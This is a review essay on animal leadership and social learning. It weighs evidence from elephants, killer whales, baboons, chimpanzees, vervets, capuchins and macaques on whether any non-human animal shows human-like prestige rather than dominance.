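*Matriarchs as repositories of social knowledge in African elephants* (2001) reports that families with older matriarchs had more calves. It suggests that better social knowledge may be the reason, though elephants with better land might both live longer and breed more.

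The second experiment, in 2011, used lion roars. McComb's team made 72 playbacks to 39 elephant families, using the roars of either one or three lions, male or female, according to the Deccan Herald. Male lions are about 50% heavier than females. CBS News' *Older elephants demo anti-lion moves* says it typically takes seven lionesses to kill an elephant, but two males can do it.

All the families responded more strongly to three lions than to one. Only those with matriarchs of about 60 or older bunched more often and faster in response to male lions than to lionesses. Older matriarchs were no more sensitive to lionesses than younger ones, so general nervousness is unlikely to explain the result.

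Age is only a stand-in for knowledge, however. To separate the two, *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* (Shannon, Cordes and colleagues, 2022) compared matriarchs aged 50 or younger in Amboseli with those in South Africa's Pilanesberg National Park. Wildlife managers had stocked Pilanesberg mainly with 76 young orphans after culling the adults in their families, so these elephants grew up with almost no elders to learn from.

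Amboseli families bunched more often when they heard three lions than when they heard one, while Pilanesberg families showed no clear difference. Pilanesberg families bunched in 57% of all playbacks, compared with 40% in Amboseli, so they were no less wary overall. The researchers analysed the two parks separately. On the model's scale, the effect of hearing three lions rather than one was 0.40 in Amboseli (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.70) and 0.16 in Pilanesberg (−0.08 to 0.39). These intervals overlap, so the results suggest that experience matters but don't firmly establish that the parks differ. The Pilanesberg orphans had also been through a cull, which may have affected how they responded to any threat.

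These experiments provide good evidence that a family benefits from an experienced matriarch, but much less that it follows her *because* she is experienced. When she raises her head and moves, the others may react as they would to any alarmed adult. She is often their mother or another relative, and *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* notes that older, larger females are also socially dominant. The Pilanesberg orphans also formed groups, each led by a dominant female, although none of these leaders had grown up with experienced elders. So elephants seem to follow a leader even when she has had little chance to learn.

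The findings may not apply to all elephants. CMS (2023), a document from a workshop on animal culture, links older matriarchs to better calf survival in droughts, but says matriarchs may be less central among forest and Asian elephants.

### Why do old killer whales lead when salmon are scarce?

Female killer whales can live for decades after their last calf. If old females know where to find food, their relatives could benefit from following them, especially when food is scarce. In *Ecological Knowledge, Leadership, and the Evolution of Menopause in Killer Whales*, Brent, Franks and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in a population that feeds mainly on salmon off British Columbia and Washington. They analysed 751 hours of video of 102 whales, filmed over nine summers, and counted the whale at the front of a travelling group as its leader.

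Adult females led more than adult males. Females aged 35 or over (the average age at last reproduction) led more than younger adult females. The estimated difference was 0.50. If this is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such models, an older female had about 1.6 times the odds of leading. Older females led more in years with few salmon, whereas younger females led about equally in good and bad years.

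The link with salmon is the most interesting result, because a habit of swimming in front wouldn't obviously depend on the food supply. But the link is fragile, because it barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and depends on differences between only nine summers. The study also didn't measure what any whale knew.

Sons were more likely than daughters to follow their mothers. An earlier study of the same population found that a son's risk of dying rose up to 8.7-fold in the year after his mother's death, compared with 2.7-fold for a daughter. Brent and colleagues argue that mothers have more to gain from helping sons. A son mates outside the group, so his offspring don't compete with his mother's group for food.

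This might explain why old females lead, but it doesn't require their followers to know who is well informed. Brent and colleagues think sons are unlikely to know whether their mothers have useful information. A son might follow his mother because of their bond, which good experiences such as sharing food could strengthen.

### How can a few informed animals steer a group?

Followers may not need to recognise expertise. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated groups in which a few members knew which way to go, but no member could tell which ones knew.

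Each simulated animal follows two rules. If another animal is too close, it turns away. Otherwise, it moves towards its neighbours and lines up with them. These rules give it a desired direction, *d*. An uninformed animal simply goes that way, apart from small random errors. An informed animal also has a preferred direction, *g*, such as the way to food, and combines the two:

(*d* + *ωg*) / |*d* + *ωg*|

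Here *d* and *g* are arrows of length 1, and *ω* is how much weight the animal gives to its own information. Dividing by the length of the combined arrow leaves only a direction. Suppose an informed animal's neighbours are drawing it north and it knows of food to the east. It heads about 27 degrees east of north if *ω* is 0.5, and north-east if *ω* is 1.

When an informed animal turns towards food, its neighbours partly line up with its new direction, and their neighbours line up with them. Uninformed animals have no preference of their own, so nothing consistently pulls the group back. Over many steps, the whole group turns towards the food.

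Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals to reach the same accuracy. Couzin and colleagues mention that about 5% of a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest. With five informed animals in a group of 50, a higher *ω* made the group more accurate but more likely to split, because the informed animals sometimes left the others behind. With one informed animal, or with 25, *ω* made little difference.

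The researchers then gave two sets of informed animals different preferred directions. When the directions were similar, the group took a direction between them. When they were far apart, the group chose one. It usually chose the one with more supporters, even if the split was only six to five, without any animal having to count them.

A group could also favour its better-informed members. In one simulation, ten animals knew their direction precisely and another ten were uncertain about theirs, and the group tended to go with the first ten. This is probably because the uncertain animals pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel each other out.

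Informed animals in the model also tended to end up at the front, so an observer would see knowledgeable animals ahead of the rest, as with the killer whales, even though no follower had recognised an expert. Real animals might still recognise experts. Elephants can tell individual callers apart, an ability the model leaves out, and might also learn which companions make good decisions.

### Do baboons follow rank or numbers?

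For *Dominance and affiliation mediate despotism in a social primate*, King, Douglas and colleagues (2008) put out maize for two groups of wild chacma baboons in Namibia, one with 22 adults and one with 14. The patches were too small for most of the group to feed at once, so a few high-ranking animals could keep most of the maize.

King (2008), a thesis that describes the experiment in more detail, reports what happened over 80 days of testing, 40 for each group. The whole group went to the patch on 60 days, stayed away on 14, and split up on 6. The dominant male usually arrived first and generally ate the most. Most of the others took fewer bites than they would have taken while foraging elsewhere for the same length of time. (A bite of maize may be worth more than a bite of wild food, which could make their losses smaller than the count suggests, but some baboons rarely got into the patch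 at all.)

There is good evidence that the others were following the male and not just going to the same place. The smaller group stayed away on 12 days, and on nine of those days he was guarding a fertile female. He never guarded one on days when the group went.

But his followers had little reason to rely on his knowledge. They probably knew where the patch was too, because test days were counted only after the group had found it. High-ranking baboons arrived soon after him, presumably to get some of the food. Other baboons tended to arrive earlier if they had strong grooming ties with him, while genetic relatedness made no clear difference. King suggests that friendship with the dominant male brings long-term benefits, such as protection for infants, that outweigh a few poor meals.

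In 2015, Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin, Damien Farine and others published a study of everyday movements in a troop of olive baboons in Kenya. They fitted 25 baboons with GPS collars and used a computer program to find moments when one baboon moved away from another and either was followed or came back. The University of Oxford's *Baboon troop movements are 'democratic'* reports that females and low-ranking baboons influenced where the troop went.

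A baboon was more likely to follow when several others had set off in the same direction. *Baboons follow the majority* (2015) reports that when others set off in directions less than about 90 degrees apart, followers took a path between them. When the angle was larger, followers chose one direction, usually the one with more baboons. The preference of the highest-ranking animal had no special effect.

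This is close to what Couzin and colleagues' model predicts. *Compromise or choose* found the same pattern in two groups of vulturine guineafowl, an African bird, although males were more likely than females to attract followers.

The baboon result is weaker because the researchers had not yet accounted for terrain. If five baboons head for the same gap in the bushes, a sixth may go there to use the gap rather than to follow the others. The team planned to map the area with a drone to check.

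The two baboon studies differ in ways that help reconcile their results. In Namibia, one male could take most of an unusually rich reward, which gave him a strong reason to lead. In Kenya, the troop was making ordinary decisions about where to go. The studies also involved different species, and leadership varies even among baboons with similar societies. According to *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society*, any adult Guinea baboon can start a departure, whereas males dominate these decisions in hamadryas baboons.

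Friendship may influence where baboons go. *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement* used GPS data from a wild troop and found that the positions of four to six neighbours best predicted where a baboon would go next. But over periods longer than ten minutes, its preferred companions were the best predictor.

### Do any of these leaders have prestige?

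None of these cases passes all four tests of prestige.

| Followers | Leader cannot compel them | Knowledge attracts them | They give something up | No simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant families | Unclear, since old females are dominant | Not shown | No sign of it | Fails: age, rank and kinship |
| Killer whales | Unclear | Not shown | No sign of it | Fails: age and kinship |
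| Baboons in Namibia | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails: rank and grooming ties |
| Baboons in Kenya | Passes, since they also followed low-ranking animals | Not tested | Not measured | Fails: going with the larger number |

Only the Namibian baboons clearly gave something up to follow a leader. The male they followed could hurt them and probably knew no more about the patch than they did. Elephants and killer whales are better candidates for leadership based on knowledge, but their followers seem to gain safety or food without giving the leader anything in return.

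To test whether followers recognise expertise, researchers could repeatedly show one animal where they had hidden food, then watch the group on days when that animal knew no more than the others. If its groupmates had learned that it was an expert, they should still follow it more than others of the same rank, at least for a while. If they had only been responding to its purposeful way of moving, the extra following should stop at once. Even if followers did recognise expertise, prestige would also require them to give the expert something in return, such as extra grooming for an animal that researchers had trained to get food.

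## Whom do monkeys and apes copy?

The information theory holds that prestige began with learners seeking out good teachers. If so, animals that choose whom to copy may already have part of prestige. To find out whom they copy, researchers often train two animals to get food from the same device in different ways, let the group watch both, and then give everyone access. Observers that have learned only that the device contains food should use both methods about equally. If they mostly use one demonstrator's method, that demonstrator probably influenced them more.

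One method might also be easier or more eye-catching, so researchers swap the methods between groups. *Field experiments with wild primates reveal no consistent dominance-based bias* (Botting, Whiten and colleagues, 2018) shows why this matters. Wild vervet monkeys could open a box by pivoting its door or pushing part of it inwards. They used the pivot in 1,172 of the 1,358 openings that the researchers could time, although neither method was clearly faster.

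### Did chimpanzees copy prestige?

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010), in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*. In each of two captive groups near Atlanta, they trained two females to put plastic tokens into a container in return for food. One female was older, ranked near the top of the group and had successfully introduced new behaviours before, while the other was younger, ranked near the bottom and had no such record. They used different containers, one spotted and one striped, placed 10 metres apart. The older female's container was spotted in one group and striped in the other.

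The rest of each group could watch the two females for 20 minutes a day over ten days. Both females in a pair gave the same number of demonstrations, 33 each in one group and 46 each in the other, for equal rewards. In three later test sessions, the others put more tokens into the older female's container.

The result was very unlikely to be chance when the researchers pooled all the tokens, but pooling treats each token as a separate decision, and a chimpanzee may keep using the container it started with. The comparison between individuals is more informative, but it included eight chimpanzees and tested for a difference in only one direction. Testing in both directions would put the result close to the usual cut-off for significance.

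Cognition and Culture described this experiment. Rank, age or past success could each explain the preference. Horner and colleagues accept that they can't separate the three, but they call the combination prestige because the same qualities tend to go together in prestigious people. The experiment used only two pairs of females, so something else about those individuals could also explain the preference.

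Henrich and Gil-White had argued that subordinate animals might copy dominant ones out of fear. Horner and colleagues reply that they saw no aggression over how to do the task, and that observers sat about equally far from both demonstrators. These observations make intimidation less likely, but the equal distances also give no clear sign that learners tried to get closer to the preferred female, which the information theory would predict they'd do.

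### Do chimpanzees prefer high rank or knowledge?

In *Chimpanzees copy dominant and knowledgeable individuals*, Kendal, Hopper and colleagues gave 42 captive chimpanzees in four groups a box with a door that slid left or right to release a grape. In two groups, they first trained a middle-ranking female to slide the door one way. The other two groups had to work out how to open it for themselves.

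Each group settled on one direction, which accounted for 82% to 98% of its pushes. Chimpanzees tested alone showed no overall preference, so the groups' preferences must have come from social learning. Chimpanzees that had not yet solved the task watched higher-ranking groupmates more than those of their own rank. They also watched the trained females more than others of their own or lower rank, and probably more than higher-ranking ones.

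This separates knowledge from high rank better than the token experiment did, but there were only two trained females. It's also unclear how the observers recognised the females' knowledge, since every push earned a grape, whichever chimpanzee made it. The trained females may have walked to the box more purposefully. The others had also just spent two sessions watching only these females get grapes from it.

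The title says that chimpanzees "copy" these individuals, but the evidence is mostly about whom they watched. Kendal and colleagues could not tell whether seeing a high-ranking chimpanzee had more effect than seeing a low-ranking one, because nearly everyone in a group pushed the same way. They did find that the observer's own rank mattered. On their first try, 19 of 21 low- and middle-ranking chimpanzees pushed the way they had seen most often, compared with 7 of 12 high-ranking ones.

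A later experiment found almost the opposite of a preference for high rank. Watson, Reamer and colleagues (2017), in *Socially transmitted diffusion of a novel behavior from subordinate chimpanzees*, gave each of four groups only one demonstrator. Chimpanzees used the demonstrator's method on their first try more often than chance would predict in the two groups with a low-ranking demonstrator, but not in the two with a high-ranking one. Both low-ranking demonstrators were female and both high-ranking ones male, so sex might explain the difference. Still, chimpanzees will copy a low-ranking demonstrator when they have nobody else to learn from.

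Rank may matter for social habits as well as for getting food. *Biased cultural transmission of a social custom in chimpanzees* (2023) reports that when chimpanzees clasp hands while grooming, they tend to adopt the styles of dominant individuals and of the majority.

### Do wild vervets copy high-ranking monkeys?

Female vervets are philopatric, meaning they stay in the group they were born in, while males leave when they mature. In *Selective attention to philopatric models causes directed social learning*, van de Waal, Renevey and colleagues tested whether this affects whom vervets copy. In three wild groups a dominant female demonstrated how to open one end of a box, and in three others a dominant male did.

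Monkeys were more likely to try the box after watching a female open it than after watching a male. In the groups with female demonstrators, 23 monkeys tried the box, and they chose the end the female had used more often than chance would predict. The 12 that tried it in the groups with male demonstrators chose at random. Male and female demonstrators drew similar numbers of bystanders and were about equally aggressive, but bystanders were more likely to be looking when a female opened the box. Since all the demonstrators were dominant, high rank alone was not enough to attract copying. Monkeys may copy resident females because these females know more about local food, or because group members know them better.

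Botting and colleagues then compared females of different rank. In each of three groups, the top-ranking female and one from the lower half of the female hierarchy each gave 100 demonstrations. Monkeys watched the two about equally, seeing on average 5.0 demonstrations by the top female and 4.8 by the other. The 33 monkeys that later opened a box showed no overall preference for the top female's method. High-ranking females used her method more than low-ranking females did, possibly because many of the high-ranking females were her relatives. Renevey, Bshary and van de Waal (2013), in *Philopatric vervet monkey females are the focus of social attention*, also found that vervets watched resident females largely regardless of rank.

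When a study compares just two demonstrators, the "low-ranking" one may still outrank many observers. Canteloup, Hoppitt and van de Waal (2020), in *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, avoided this problem by not training any demonstrators. They gave groups of 28 and 12 wild vervets eight boxes that opened by lifting a lid or pulling a drawer, and recorded which monkeys saw which others use each method. In all, 29 monkeys opened a box.

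An animal's method might spread because it uses the method often, because others watch it more, or because each observation of it has more effect. The researchers wanted to isolate the last of these. In simplified form, their statistical model compares a monkey's rate of learning a method with that of a monkey that has never seen it. The ratio is

1 + *s*<sub>H</sub>*n*<sub>H</sub> + *s*<sub>L</sub>*n*<sub>L</sub>

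Here *n*<sub>H</sub> and *n*<sub>L</sub> are the numbers of times the monkey has seen higher- and lower-ranking groupmates use the method, and *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the effects of each observation. The estimates were 0.23 for *s*<sub>H</sub> and 0 for *s*<sub>L</sub>. Seeing higher-ranking monkeys use a method ten times would therefore make a monkey learn it 3.3 times as fast, while seeing lower-ranking monkeys do so would make no difference.

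These estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.02 to 1.09 and 0 to 0.59. But a model in which monkeys learned only from higher-ranking monkeys had about 70% of the statistical support, compared with 11% for a model in which rank made no difference. The researchers found little evidence that monkeys preferred to copy relatives, females or adults.

The preference for copying high-ranking monkeys applied to the first method a monkey learned. A monkey that knew one method was about 31 times as likely to discover the other by itself, and nearly all of them ended up preferring to lift the lid. So rank may affect whom a monkey first learns from without determining which method it keeps using.

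### Do monkeys copy what works best?

In most of these experiments both methods earned the same reward, so observers had no reason to prefer one. In nature, though, some methods work much better than others. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, studied such a case in a group of 25 wild white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica. They gave the monkeys panamá fruits, which have a hard husk and stinging hairs. Most of the group had little or no experience of the fruit, but some adults had grown up in other groups where it was common.

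Over 75 days the monkeys used seven techniques on more than 1,400 fruits. Splitting the seam with the canine teeth worked best. It succeeded 88.5% of the time and typically took 42 seconds, while chewing a hole succeeded 65.5% of the time and typically took three and a half minutes. A male that had joined from another group introduced the canine technique, which became the most common.

To work out how it spread, the researchers modelled each monkey's choices one after another. The chance of choosing technique *i* is

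(1 − *γ*)*I*<sub>*i*</sub> + *γS*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *I*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance based on the monkey's own successes and failures, *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance based on what it has seen others do in the past two weeks, and *γ* is the weight it gives to others. *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is proportional to

*N*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*f*</sup> × e<sup>*B*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>

*N*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the monkey has seen the technique. *B*<sub>*i*</sub> combines other cues, such as how quickly the fruit opened and whether the demonstrator was old, a relative or the top-ranking (alpha) animal. The researchers estimate a separate weight for each cue.

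Suppose a monkey has seen a common technique eight times and a rare one twice, and all other cues are equal. If *f* is 1, social information gives the rare technique a 20% chance. If *f* is 2, the monkey conforms and the chance falls to about 6%. The estimate for the capuchins was 0.38, which gives a 37% chance, so they paid extra attention to rare techniques. If the rare technique also worked better, and this doubled its weight, the chance would rise to 54%.

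A model that included every cue fitted the data best. In that model, pay-off had the largest estimated weight (1.02), followed by the demonstrator's age (0.69), while the weight for alpha rank was close to zero (−0.11). Barrett and colleagues conclude that the technique spread mainly because monkeys copied what worked. But the weights are very uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.84 to 0.93, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of rank. Older monkeys were also better at opening the fruit, which makes it hard to separate copying good techniques from copying older monkeys.

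The monkeys relied much more on their own experience than on others, giving others an average weight (*γ*) of 0.14. Younger monkeys relied more on others than older ones did, but some of the youngest never adopted the canine technique, probably because their mouths were too small and weak.

Vervets seem to use both pay-off and rank. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* (2021), Canteloup, Cera and colleagues gave unshelled peanuts to the two groups from the box experiment and used a similar model. In the larger group, biting the side of the shell worked 47% of the time, compared with 8% for biting the top and 5% for using the hands. Side-biting became the most common technique. When the researchers tested one cue at a time, pay-off explained the monkeys' choices best and rank came second. The first monkey in the larger group to open a peanut was a low-ranking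 male that had recently joined.

Whom monkeys copy may also depend on which demonstrator gets more food. *Payoff- and sex-biased social learning interact in a wild primate population*, by Bono, Whiten and colleagues, describes an experiment in which male demonstrators got more food than female ones. Male vervets then favoured the males' technique, but females did not.

### Why might an animal watch its superiors?

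Monkeys and apes don't always watch high-ranking animals more, and those they watch more are not always those they copy more.

| Experiment | Did they watch high-rankers more? | Did they copy high-rankers more? |
|---|---|---|
| Kendal and colleagues, chimpanzees | Yes, before solving the task | Unclear |
| Botting and colleagues, vervets | Not overall | Not overall |
| Canteloup and colleagues, vervets with boxes | No clear difference | Yes |
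| Canteloup and colleagues, vervets with peanuts | Yes | Yes, but pay-off mattered more |

Even where animals do watch their superiors more, they may be watching in case of attack, and might pick up a superior's technique along the way. Kendal and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because only chimpanzees that hadn't solved the task watched high-rankers more. If fear of attack were the reason, chimpanzees that already knew how to get a grape should have watched high-rankers more too, since they were in just as much danger.

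The vervet box experiment is harder to interpret. Its statistical model accounts for how often each monkey watched, but the researchers counted a monkey as watching if it faced the box with a clear view from up to 30 metres away. A monkey that looked more intently at dangerous groupmates could learn more from each observation without valuing their skill.

Tolerance also affects who learns from whom, because an observer must get close enough to see what another animal is doing. Botting and colleagues found that juveniles watched more of the top female's demonstrations than adults did, and suggest that she may have let juveniles come closer. *Social attention biases in juvenile wild vervet monkeys* reports that juveniles mainly watch relatives while foraging. *Social tolerance and role model diversity increase tool use learning opportunities* (Nodé-Langlois, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) reports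 that tolerance gives young wild chimpanzees more chances to learn to use tools. An apparent preference for learning from certain animals may therefore partly reflect which animals let others watch from nearby.

High-ranking animals can also keep others away from the food. They then use the device more, so the rest of the group sees their method more often. In both the box and peanut experiments, higher-ranking vervets opened more of the food. The models account for this by including what each monkey saw, but a researcher who looked only at which method became popular would mistake control of the food for influence.

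### Is copying a form of deference?

These experiments give good evidence that monkeys and apes copy selectively, though the cues they use vary with the species and the task. The experiments give much less evidence of prestige, because copying requires little of the observer and gives the demonstrator nothing. The researchers recorded which method an animal used and often whom it watched, but did not test whether it then gave the demonstrator anything in return.

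Animals can also copy lower-ranking ones. Watson and colleagues saw a subordinate chimpanzee invent a better way to open the box and a dominant one then copy the method. The alpha male capuchin switched to the canine technique after the newcomer introduced it. Neither case suggests that the higher-ranking animal started to yield to the other.

Close watching isn't a reliable sign of admiration. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* (2026) reports that wild chimpanzees peer at many groupmates from an early age, during everyday activities such as feeding and grooming, and may do so for several reasons.

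The experiments also do not show prestige-biased learning, which researchers have tested in human adults and children. Researchers could test for it in animals by giving audiences of different sizes to two equally skilled demonstrators of the same age and rank, and then seeing which one a newcomer copies.

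## Is prestige new in humans or an extension of primate status?

A few experiments come closer to testing for prestige than the copying studies. In each, researchers gave one monkey the ability to produce food for its group, then recorded how the others treated that monkey.

### Do monkeys reward a groupmate that can get food?

Stammbach (1988), in *Group Responses To Specially Skilled Individuals in a Macaca Fascicularis Group*, studied long-tailed macaques that all knew how to get food by pulling a lever. Stammbach then trained one low-ranking monkey in a subgroup to use a harder machine, which required pulling three levers in the right order to release food. Eight monkeys took on this role, one after another.

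High-ranking monkeys at first chased the specialist away from the food. They gradually stopped, and the specialist soon let them sit nearby. Some monkeys followed the specialist to the machine or got there before it, so they seem to have learned what the specialist was about to do.

After each feeding session, Stammbach left the machine off and kept watching. The other monkeys still stayed close to the specialist and groomed it more. In most of the relationships that became friendlier, the extra grooming or closeness correlated with how much food the monkey had gained. But only 7 of the 55 relationships between a specialist and another monkey changed in all the ways Stammbach had predicted.

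Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, tested whether this kind of reward depends on how many animals can supply the food. They trained one low-ranking female in each of two wild groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa to touch the lid of a container, which a researcher then opened by remote control. Yong (2009), in *Monkeynomics*, adds that the container held five pieces of apple, which the monkeys could see but not reach. Before the experiment, each female had spent much more time grooming others than they spent grooming her. In the hour after she opened the container, they groomed her for longer than she groomed them.

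The researchers then trained a second low-ranking female to open a second container. All four providers received more grooming, relative to how much they gave, than they had before they could provide food. But the first provider in each group lost part of her gain. *Vervet monkeys*, a web page by co-author Ronald Noë, puts the fall at about half the gain. (*Monkey economy works* (2009), a press release, reports that the others groomed her half as often, which would be a bigger fall.)

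Fruteau and colleagues see this as supply and demand, since a second supplier made the first less valuable. A simpler explanation may be that monkeys groom a provider in proportion to the food she supplies. According to Yong, the researchers divided the same amount of apple between the two containers, so the first female now provided only about half as much food. In that case, her gain in grooming would halve even if the monkeys never compared her with her rival.

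#### Did the providers rise in rank?

There is no clear sign that the specialists rose in rank. Stammbach still describes them as subordinate, and a monkey that stops chasing a specialist about to produce food may not yield to it in other situations.

*Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* describes a later vervet experiment that shows how much a provider could gain without a higher rank. Each provider refused to open the container while any monkey that outranked her was within about 10 metres. Depending on the group, three, five or eight monkeys had to learn to keep away at the same time, and they learned one by one, from the highest-ranking down. The provider could therefore influence when her superiors ate, but they could still take most of the food once the container was open.

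Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024), in *What you have, not who you know*, recorded aggression and submission as well as grooming. They trained a female rhesus macaque, ranked 42nd of 83 adults, to pull a lever that seemed to open a feeder, and compared the four weeks when she did this with the four weeks before. Her balance of grooming improved, and she received seven peaceful bared-teeth displays of submission, up from none. But she also gave six of these displays, up from one, and aggressive acts against her rose from 10 to 36. Being able to provide food seems to have made her a target as well as a valued companion, though an experiment with one provider can't rule out coincidence.

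### How does paying for a service differ from respect?

In biological market theory, animals exchange goods and services with the partners that offer them the most, and how much they give in return depends on supply. Similarly, a household with a burst pipe will pay a lot to the only plumber in town, less if a second one sets up, and nothing more once the pipe is fixed.

By contrast, the young surgeon's respect for an older one continues when nobody needs an operation, and it extends to the older surgeon's opinions on subjects outside surgery, such as wine. Other trainees may notice this and start to respect him too, even if they have never seen him operate.

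The difference is partly one of degree. Human experts can also lose followers when a better expert appears, so the vervets' response to a second provider doesn't rule out prestige. A better test is what happens when an animal can no longer provide the service.

O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, ran an experiment with one zoo group and two wild ones. Guinea baboons live in small units of one breeding male with one or more females and their young, and several units form a party. In each party, the researchers trained one male to pull a lever on a box that released peanuts for him and those around him, and they locked the lever if any other baboon tried it. They observed him for 10 to 12 days before introducing the box, 10 to 15 days while he used it, and 10 to 12 days after removing it.

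Females in his unit groomed him much more while he had the box. On average, an extra hour of eating peanuts went with a rise in a female's grooming from 1.6% to 17.7% of the time the researchers watched him. In the wild groups, these females also started more fights near him, going from about one every ten hours to one every two and a half hours. Grooming and fighting returned to their earlier levels within two weeks of the box's removal.

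This looks much more like grooming in exchange for food than lasting respect. The females whose behaviour changed most were those that had eaten most, though a female responding to his skill could have learned about it just by watching. The male also gained no new grooming partners. Of the 93 baboons nearby when he used the box, 43 ate the food but only 13 groomed him, all of them females in his own unit. Other males ate large amounts but treated him as before.

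O'Hearn and colleagues' results count against a halo effect, in which skill at one task makes an animal seem good at everything. They point out that the females might still have recognised a narrow skill, such as being good at this box, which stopped mattering when the box disappeared.

Evidence from other species is less clear. In an experiment by Ipek Kulahci and others, ring-tailed lemurs that groupmates often saw solving a food puzzle received more grooming afterwards. Lee and Yamamoto (2023), in a review also called *The evolution of prestige*, report that the effect lasted beyond the experiment. That would make the grooming more than an immediate reward, but Blersch and colleagues note that the lemur and vervet experiments covered only hours or days. Lemurs that were already becoming popular might also have had more groupmates around to watch them.

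O'Hearn and colleagues also cite an experiment in which chimpanzees used what they had seen of others' skill to choose a partner for the same kind of task. So chimpanzees may recognise ability, whereas baboons respond mainly to results. Choosing a good partner isn't deference, though, and the experiment didn't require chimpanzees to apply what they had seen to a different kind of task.

Skills that animals acquire naturally don't always attract others. *Meat Acquisition Skill and Male Reproductive Success in Guinea Baboons* tested whether females prefer males that catch and share meat more often, and AlphaGalileo's *When meat doesn't matter* reports that females do not.

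### Did prestige evolve because of human culture?

Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige is an adaptation to cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on the skills it learned from the one before. The best argument for this view is that human experts have unusually valuable knowledge. A kayak combines the discoveries of many people, so its builder knows things that a beginner might never work out alone. If an animal can learn a skill by trial and error, or from a few glances at a neighbour, it has little reason to defer to an expert. Lenfesty and Morgan conclude that prestige evolved only in humans because no other species relies on culture enough to need it.

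Some chimpanzee skills, such as cracking nuts with stones, take years to learn. But a young chimpanzee can usually learn them by watching its mother, who has her own reasons to tolerate being watched. Deferring to an unrelated expert is worthwhile only when the expert knows much more than the learner's family.

The food experiments can't show whether monkeys would give something in return for knowledge. The vervets and Guinea baboons had nothing useful to learn from the provider, because researchers controlled which animals could open the box. The lack of evidence for such an exchange is therefore weak support for the view that only humans make it.

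### Does prestige build on an older attraction to useful partners?

The primatologist Bernard Chapais argues that human prestige is an extension of primate status. On his account, primate rank has a competitive side, based on force, and a cooperative side, based on what a high-ranking animal can do for others. A subordinate grooms a powerful female partly because she is good at winning conflicts and might help it win one. Chapais regards this attraction as an early form of prestige and thinks human admiration for experts evolved from it. Cumulative culture then greatly increased the number of things a person could be good at, from hunting to medicine.

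He goes further and argues that competence is the only route to high status, because dominance itself requires competence. Zeng and colleagues list him among the researchers who doubt that coercion matters much for human status.

The strength of this theory is that it requires fewer new traits to have evolved. Monkeys already groom useful companions, try to stay near them and compete for their company, and people behave similarly around experts. If our ancestors did so too, they only had to evolve an attraction to a wider range of abilities.

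Grooming a powerful animal is ambiguous evidence, because the groomer may want an ally or may want to avoid a bite. The experiments with low-ranking providers largely rule out fear and support the idea that primates value useful partners. They give less support to the idea that admiration grew out of an attraction to high rank, because the monkeys were attracted to low-ranking companions.

One can also accept that attraction to useful partners predates humans without accepting that competence is the only route to status. A bully needs some ability to win fights, but a victim who hands over food to avoid a beating gains nothing else from that ability.

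### Do some animals already have prestige?

Lee and Yamamoto argue that researchers have rarely looked for prestige in animals because they assumed it was unique to humans. They distinguish prestige from leverage by its connection with learning. A fertile female, for example, can have leverage over males because they can't take a fertilisable egg by force, but this doesn't make her a model for others to learn from.

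They see bonobos as a promising species in which to look for prestige. The oldest females tend to lead when a wild group sets off, whereas among males rank predicts who leads and age does not. Others may follow the old females out of respect for their knowledge, but this evidence has the same problem as the elephant evidence, since old females differ from young ones in many other ways.

The copying studies show only that some animals learn more from older or more experienced groupmates. This is not enough to support Lee and Yamamoto's conclusion that animals already show prestige-biased learning.

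The best-known claim of prestige in an animal concerns Arabian babblers, desert birds that raise their young in groups. One bird often watches for predators while the others feed. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that babblers compete to stand guard and to feed one another, because a bird that can bear the burden of helping shows its quality and gains prestige.

Critics offer the simpler explanation that a well-fed bird loses little by standing guard. Jonathan Wright and others found that babblers guarded more when researchers gave them extra food. This fits the critics' view but doesn't refute Zahavi's, because a well-fed bird could also show off more easily. Evidence that other babblers defer to a good guard because of its guarding, rather than its rank, would support Zahavi more strongly.

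Harvey (2014), in *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics*, accepts that displays of prestige can sometimes replace displays of dominance in animals that breed cooperatively. But he argues that subordinates can gain little from these displays of prestige, because the top breeders police the group and keep most of the benefits.

### How do the animal cases score on the four tests?

| Case | Recipient cannot compel deference | Skill attracts it | Followers give something up | No simpler explanation |
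|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques and a lever specialist | Mostly passes: low rank | Unclear: skill or food | Passes: grooming | Mostly passes |
| Vervets and a food provider | Mostly passes: low rank | Not shown: food may be enough | Passes: grooming | Mostly passes |
| Rhesus macaques and a food provider | Unclear: middle rank | Not shown | Passes: grooming | Unclear: only one provider |
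| Guinea baboons and a lever specialist | Unclear | Not shown: grooming faded | Passes: grooming | Unclear: only his own females |
| Lemurs and a puzzle solver | Unclear | Possible | Passes: grooming | Unclear: earlier popularity |
| Babblers and a guard | Unclear | Disputed | Not shown | Unclear: rank |
| Chimpanzees copying an older female | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of it | Fails: rank and age |
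| Elephants following a matriarch | Unclear | Not shown | No sign of it | Fails: age, rank and kinship |
| Namibian baboons following a male | Fails | Fails | Passes: food | Fails: rank and friendship |

The macaque and vervet experiments provide the strongest evidence because the researchers chose which low-ranking animal would provide food. Rank, age and family ties therefore can't easily explain why that animal became more popular. It remains unclear whether the other monkeys valued its ability or just the food.

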